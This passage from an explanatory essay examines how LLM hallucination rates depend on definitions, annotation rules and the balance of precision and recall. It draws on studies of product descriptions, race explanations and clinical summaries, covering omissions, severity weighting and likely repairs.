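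Omissions and fabrications may also have different causes. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) finds that models which describe images often register an object internally but lack the confidence to mention it, and attributes fabrication to a different cause. However, its main example of an "omission hallucination" is a model that answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains a spoon. A record-based scheme would label this false statement as contradicted, not omitted.

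*HALoGEN* (2025) takes a middle position and counts a deletion as a hallucination only if it introduces an unsupported fact. Suppose the Arven 5's record listed wireless charging as working only with a special case. A text that included "supports wireless charging" but left out the case would mislead the reader, while a text that didn't mention charging at all would not.

For descriptions of records, it seems better to count omissions as errors but not to call them hallucinations. Omissions and hallucinations need different fixes, and a combined total doesn't show which is needed. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) has an LLM judge rate chatbot replies on a separate ten-point scale for each. *HALoGEN*'s misleading deletions would still count as hallucinations, because the remaining words make an unsupported claim.

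A combined total would also depend heavily on which kind of error the detector finds more easily, which varies with the scheme. Xu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 85 for baseless information and 71 for omissions. GPT-5.1, prompted to use the XQDT labels, scored 18 for extra facts and 82 for omitted ones. GPT-5.1 probably did better on omissions because a judge using XQDT can go down the record to look for them but has to write each extra fact as a triple itself. Both tests used mostly artificial errors, so the figures may not hold for ordinary model output.

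### How far verdicts shift with the definition

The rescoring above covers one invented text, scored by hand. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of changing the definition across 900 answers. Three small open models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three public datasets, each with a short reference answer.

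They compared two definitions of hallucination. Under *faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if any of its claims lacks support in the reference (R ⊭ c for some claim c, in the earlier notation), so both inserted and contradicted facts count. Under *factual correctness*, an answer is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific, checkable detail that is false.

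If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "Paris, the capital of France", the addition makes the answer a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second. "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination under both, because the date is false.

A human annotator checked all 900 answers for factual correctness and labelled 401 (45%) as hallucinations. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81). GPT-5-mini then judged the same 900 answers using each definition in both a short prompt and a longer one with a decision tree. The table shows how many answers GPT-5-mini called hallucinations.

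| Definition | Short prompt | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 654 (73%) | 703 (78%) |
| Factual correctness | 394 (44%) | 397 (44%) |

Changing the definition reversed 29.6% of the verdicts with the short prompt and 34.2% with the decision tree. Changing the format while keeping the definition reversed only 4.3% to 9.9%. When the researchers cut the extra details out of answers before judging them for faithfulness, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions seem to cause much of the difference.

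Different judges can also apply the same definition differently. With the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 86% of the answers as hallucinations and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 49%. With the decision tree for factual correctness, their rates were much closer, at 48% and 44%. Using the same published prompt is therefore not enough to make two counts comparable if different models applied it.

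Based on these results, Valjakka and colleagues don't label a claim as contradicted just because it is absent from the reference. They also don't count a vague or incomplete answer as a hallucination unless it contains a false or contradictory claim.

The first half of this rule distinguishes inserted facts from contradicted ones, so it applies directly to records. A judge's prompt needs to include this distinction, especially because LLMs tend to label inserted facts as contradictions. The researchers also excuse true additions, but they recommend this only for tests of factual correctness that use general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. They accept that faithfulness is often the intended standard when a model has to work from a source, as it does when describing a record.

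The size of the shift can't be assumed to be the same for phone descriptions. A reference such as "Paris" is so short that almost any full sentence adds something to it, while a record with seven fields can support several claims. The shift for phone descriptions could still be larger. GPT-5.1 found insertions in 57% of GPT-4.1's phone descriptions, but only 0.01 incorrect claims per description. The share of faulty descriptions is therefore at least 57% if insertions count as errors and about 1% if only contradictions do.

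Length is another reason for caution. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers with at most 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers with 96 or more tokens. Phone descriptions are usually in the longer group.

### What a published count has to disclose

Many papers give too little detail for readers to account for these differences. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, five gave no definition of hallucination and 18 gave no annotation guidelines. In 11 papers, it was unclear what evidence the annotators had checked the texts against. The problem may be getting worse, since Kim and colleagues note that the share of papers that define hallucination has fallen steadily since 2021.

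The reference standard is the most important thing to disclose, because it determines whether a true insertion counts as an error. Liu and colleagues add that a definition should specify which parts of the reference the model could see. For example, an evaluator might check a description against a shop's full database when the model received only seven fields. A claim that matches the database could be a lucky guess, and a fact missing from the description might be one the model never received.

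Papers should also explain how annotators treated null values and inferences. More than half of GPT-4's marked errors in RAGTruth's data-to-text responses came from nulls, so a reader who doesn't know the rule for nulls could misjudge the model badly. The rules for inferences should cover rounding, unit conversion, arithmetic and praise.

The unit of counting matters because annotators mark the same error in different ways. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that some people highlight a noun, others the whole phrase and others the entire sentence. They asked 40 people to correct answers instead of highlighting errors, and this group found more errors and agreed more often than the original annotators. Some of the gain may have come from better tools, because the new group could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original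 annotators had only Wikipedia.

Correcting a text by rewriting it doesn't settle what counts as one error. One answer named the wrong film as a director's first, and the person correcting it deleted the year, the title and a sentence about the film's prize. That could count as one error for the wrong film or three for the deletions.

Counting errors is less sensitive to span boundaries than counting characters. Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of people who had marked the same answers differently. In 22% of the pairs, both people marked the same number of spans but one person's spans lay inside the other's, so they would report the same number of errors but different numbers of characters.

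A paper should state whether annotators looked for omissions, which facts they required each text to include, and whether they also counted a wrong value as an omission. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether zero reported omissions means that the texts were complete or that nobody checked.

For the Arven 5, all this could fit into a few lines. Annotators checked claims against the record alone, treated null as unknown, allowed arithmetic but no outside knowledge, counted each claim once, and required the description to mention every field that has a value. They found one contradicted fact, three inserted facts (one of them about an empty field) and three omitted facts, not counting the wrong display size. A reader could work out seven of the nine totals in the rescoring table from this. For the other two, Thomson and Reiter's scheme and Mishra and colleagues' scheme, the reader would also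 need the claims themselves, to check them against the phone.

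## What does a single hallucination rate hide?

Even when a paper explains exactly how its annotators counted errors, a system can have a lower hallucination rate without being more accurate, because writing less gives it fewer chances to be wrong.

Suppose each claim in a phone description has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that a description with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten claims, 23% for five and 10% for two. A developer who cut the descriptions from ten claims to two could report that the share with an unsupported claim had fallen to about a quarter of its previous level, even though the model was no more accurate.

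Measuring the share of faulty claims instead of faulty texts removes this effect, but a system can still lower its rate by leaving out the claims it is most likely to get wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) makes the same point about image captions, noting that a model can hallucinate less by saying less, but then usually misses more facts.

### Precision and recall over facts

To detect this, an evaluator needs both precision (the share of claims that the record supports) and recall (the share of required facts that the text states correctly). Efimov-Zhang and colleagues calculate both from their labels.

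If contradicted and inserted facts both count as hallucinations, the hallucination rate per claim is 1 − precision. It contains no information about recall.

Suppose two systems describe the Arven 5 under the usual instruction to mention every field that has a value. Each description must then include five facts besides the name.

> System A: The Arven 5 has a 6.1-inch display and a 4,000 mAh battery.

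> System B: The Arven 5 has a titanium frame, a 6.1-inch display and a 4,000 mAh battery. It weighs 172 g and comes in black and blue.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Required facts stated | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

System A ranks first on hallucination rate, with 0% to System B's 20%, but B ranks first when omissions also count as errors.

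F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which is also a choice. The general formula is F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), where recall counts as β times as important as precision. With β = 0.25, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.80, so A is ahead again. Reporting precision and recall separately is safer and lets readers decide how much each matters.

### The lowest rate in a 2021 study

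In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues trained small neural networks to write the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography from the article's table of facts. About 62% of the real first sentences contain information that isn't in the table, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported information.

One obvious remedy is to clean the training sentences. The researchers used an automatic scorer to find words the table didn't support, deleted them, and trained a standard model on what was left. Their own method kept the full sentences and used three parallel components, for content, hallucination and fluency. During training, it switched between the content and hallucination components depending on whether the table supported the current word.

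| Model | Hallucinated words | Precision | Recall | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.20% | 79.75% | 45.02% | 13.8 |
| Standard, filtered data | 0.74% | 80.90% | 42.48% | 12.0 |
| Three components | 1.43% | 79.00% | 46.40% | 14.6 |

Precision and recall here measure overlapping word sequences, which is cruder than judging facts one by one. The model trained on filtered data had the lowest hallucination rate of all the systems tested, but it also wrote the shortest sentences and had lower recall than either of the other models in the table. Given a record that describes Wayne R. Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist born on 23 August 1934, it wrote only that he "is a professor".

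The figure of 0.74% is probably too low, because the scorer that measured hallucinations had also filtered the training data. But human raters agreed that the filtered model was more accurate, finding 86.1% of its sentences fully factual, compared with 76.6% for the three-component model. They also found that it expressed fewer facts from the table, an average of 4.07 compared with 4.46.

The model gained that accuracy while losing 0.4 of a fact per sentence, which may be an acceptable trade. But it also wrote less fluently, especially on a second, noisier dataset, where raters judged only 29% of its sentences fluent or mostly fluent. Rebuffel and colleagues attribute this to the training sentences, many of which were incomplete after filtering.

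### Precision and recall in newer models

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked six LLMs to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when a driver changed tyres, using only the timing data. A program had already derived the facts that each explanation should cover, so it was possible to calculate recall. The table gives the results in Portuguese.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per text |
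|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, and Claude had the lowest precision but the highest F1. Grok's lead in precision over GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between Grok and Claude is large.

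A model can have high precision without low recall. In English, Claude and Grok had the two highest scores for both precision and F1.

Both measures also depend on what the checking program can recognise. In one case, the data named two drivers and indicated that one was protecting a teammate. A model supplied the teammate's name, "Verstappen", and added that the episode had affected the championship. The model still got perfect precision because the program had no category for such claims. Scripts that calculate the slot error rate miss the Arven 5's titanium frame for the same reason.

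A combined quality score can hide omissions too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or an LLM had written each one. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both groups. The LLM's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the LLM's.

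### Does the type of error predict harm?

Even separate precision and recall scores count every error the same, whether it costs a customer money or nobody notices it. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) examined the consequences of errors in hotel highlights that an LLM had written from hotel descriptions. Highlights are very short summaries that help travellers choose a hotel.

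Crowdworkers labelled errors in 496 pairs of descriptions and highlights, with two people for each pair. They chose from three labels much like Kasner and Dušek's: *non-checkable*, *misleading* and *incorrect*. They found no errors in 58% of the highlights, non-checkable content in 20%, misleading content in 19% and incorrect content in 7%. Some highlights had more than one type.

The researchers then rated the likely business impact of 60 marked spans.

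| Impact | Spans |
|---|---|
| None, because there was no real error | 32 |
| Low: customers are unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium: customers might complain but not ask for compensation | 13 |
| High: customers may want compensation, or the company's reputation may suffer | 2 |

Incorrect information most often had a higher impact, followed by non-checkable information. That order seems plausible for the Arven 5 too, since a customer can check a wrong display size against the shop's own specification sheet.

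The evidence for it is thin, however. Only 28 of the spans contained real errors, spread across three labels. The guidelines also defined "incorrect" to include severe errors, such as naming the wrong place, so the definition itself creates part of the link between this label and impact. The sources were prose descriptions rather than records, which makes it harder to show that a fact is absent. The study did not label omissions, because each highlight was meant to pick out only a few attractive features.

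The crowdworkers' labels were poor as well. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight claiming that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Over half of the marks the experts checked were false alarms, so the true share of error-free highlights is probably above 58%. The sample can't show how far above, because the experts checked 20 marks for each label though some labels were much more common than others.

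LLM judges did not solve the problem. GPT-4o marked 556 spans, while the two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315. It overused the "incorrect" label in particular, which would make the highlighted spans seem more harmful than they were. Gemma 3 marked 178 spans and used "non-checkable" too rarely. o3-mini marked very few errors, but those it marked were accurate. Because many human marks were wrong, Gemma's total could be closer to the true number of errors than the human totals, but that doesn't mean it found the right errors.

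### Harm from errors in medical summaries

There seems to be no comparable study of harm from descriptions of product records. The closest evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where the sources are mostly clinicians' notes or conversations.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) uses three error types that closely match contradicted, inserted and omitted facts. An error counts as an "inaccuracy" if the original note contained the correct value, and as a "hallucination" if it did not. An emergency physician scored each error in 100 GPT-4 summaries for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The last column below is the mean score multiplied by the number of errors.

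| Error | Summaries affected | Number of errors | Mean harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 42% | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Omission | 47% | at least 47 | 0.67 | at least 31 |

Inaccuracies had the highest average score but the lowest total, because GPT-4 made so few of them. With only ten inaccuracies and one scorer, the gap between 0.70 and 0.67 is not meaningful. The lower average for hallucinations also hides the worst error in the study, a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. The next two worst errors were omissions, of an emergency stroke alert and of an eye pressure measurement.

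Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a similar pattern, in which hallucinations were more likely to be serious than omissions, but omissions led to more serious errors in total. Doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from recorded consultations, and called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 (17%) of 1,712 omitted sentences. The researchers counted statements that contradict the consultation as hallucinations, so the figures don't separate contradicted facts from inserted ones.

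The imbalance persists in newer models. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared physicians with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on records for 256 poisoning patients. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 1.62, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. The physicians and both models averaged between 0.24 and 0.28 fabrications per record.

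Zhu and colleagues also report significantly more high-harm records from the models (5 for GPT-5.1 and 8 for DeepSeek) than from the physicians (2). But a standard chi-squared test on those three counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, not the reported 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't break down the harm scores by error type, so it doesn't link the high-harm records to omissions in particular.

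### Weighting errors by severity

An evaluator can combine frequency and severity in one score. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a method from engineering in which reviewers rate each kind of failure on three five-point scales: how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect. Detection matters because an error that somebody corrects in time does no harm. A simple version of the idea is:

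expected harm = sum over error types of n × s × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of errors of one type, s is their severity, and d is the chance that somebody catches each one before the text reaches readers.

Suppose two more systems each make 70 errors per hundred phone descriptions (all the numbers are invented).

| Error type | System C | System D | Severity | Chance that an editor catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
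| Contradicted | 10 | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| Inserted | 40 | 10 | 3 | 90% |
| Omitted | 20 | 50 | 2 | 20% |
| Expected harm without an editor | 210 | 180 | | |
| Expected harm with an editor | 49 | 88 | | |

System D has fewer hallucinations than System C (20 against 50) and is the better choice if the shop publishes the descriptions unchecked. If an editor reviews them first, C is better, because the editor removes most of its insertions but can't easily see what D has left out.

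The low detection rate for omissions is a reasonable assumption because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a person checking for omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. But an editor who checked the Arven 5's seven fields one by one would probably catch many more than 20% of omissions.

The main objection to severity weights is that they depend on how people use the text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency physicians and primary care doctors wanted different facts about their patients, but the tool used one prompt for everyone. Asgari and colleagues likewise say that the best omission rate depends on the context and on who receives the note. A published severity score is therefore hard to reuse unless the paper also gives the raw counts, so readers can apply their own weights.

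Harm also varies within each type of error. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hallucinations had the lowest average harm but included the most dangerous error. If resources allow, scoring each error separately is better than giving every error with the same label the same weight. Adding the scores, however, treats seven errors rated 1 (distress or inconvenience) as equivalent to one rated 7 (possible death), which few patients would accept. Counting the most serious errors separately avoids this.

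### What each label suggests about the repair

Labels can also help a developer decide what to fix, although the evidence for most repairs is incomplete.

**Contradicted facts.** Kochelka and colleagues tested models with false records and found that models relying on memory over the record explains very little of why descriptions contradict it, for example by giving the wrong display size. Faithfulness was only 0.05 points lower for false records than for true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative lowered the average score by about 0.01. Scores also fell as the number of facts in the record increased, so shorter records may be worth trying, but this was not a controlled test of record length.

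Checking a draft against the record looks more promising. Over a few rounds, Santillana gave GPT-5.4 mini lists of its contradicted claims to correct and missing facts to add, and precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The program that wrote the lists also seems to have calculated the score, so some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to that program's checks.

**Inserted facts.** The 2021 filtering experiment is good evidence that extra information in training texts causes insertions, at least in small models trained for one task. Developers who only prompt an LLM can't change its training data, but they can check the record for gaps. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues found, 15, including the supposed stroke, filled in passages that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy. These gaps resemble the null values in RAGTruth that models treat as "no".

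A developer could therefore tell the model what an empty field means, or remove the field. Asgari and colleagues similarly told GPT-4 to write "unknown" for missing details. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 over 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 10. The researchers rewrote other parts of the prompt at the same time, so it is unclear how much the "unknown" rule contributed.

When a description omits a fact, the first thing to check is whether the fact was in the model's input, because a better prompt can't recover it if it wasn't. Kahl and colleagues' tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that it had summarised just two notes as a result.

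If a description omits a fact that was in the input, the prompt may be the cause. Over four versions of another prompt, Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell from 4 to 3. They tested each version on the same 25 consultations, so the final prompt may work less well on new ones.

Asking models for completeness may not help. When Santillana asked five models to state every fact the data supported, mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. This odd result could be a measurement error, and Santillana warns that failed attempts to extract claims can artificially lower recall.

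**Unverifiable facts** may reflect missing evidence rather than a fault in the model. If descriptions of the Arven 5 often mention the frame, the shop could add the frame material to the record, and the claim would then be either supported or contradicted. The only way to fix the remark about the designers' pride is to delete it. These suggestions follow from the definitions, and none of the studies above tested them.

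Different types of error do not necessarily have different causes. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, hallucinations and omissions often rose and fell together. When GPT-4 had to list the facts from a consultation before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25, compared with an earlier prompt without this step. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health advice, suggests that the causes may differ, with hallucinations coming from overconfidence and omissions from a failure to turn a person's story into the safety information they need.
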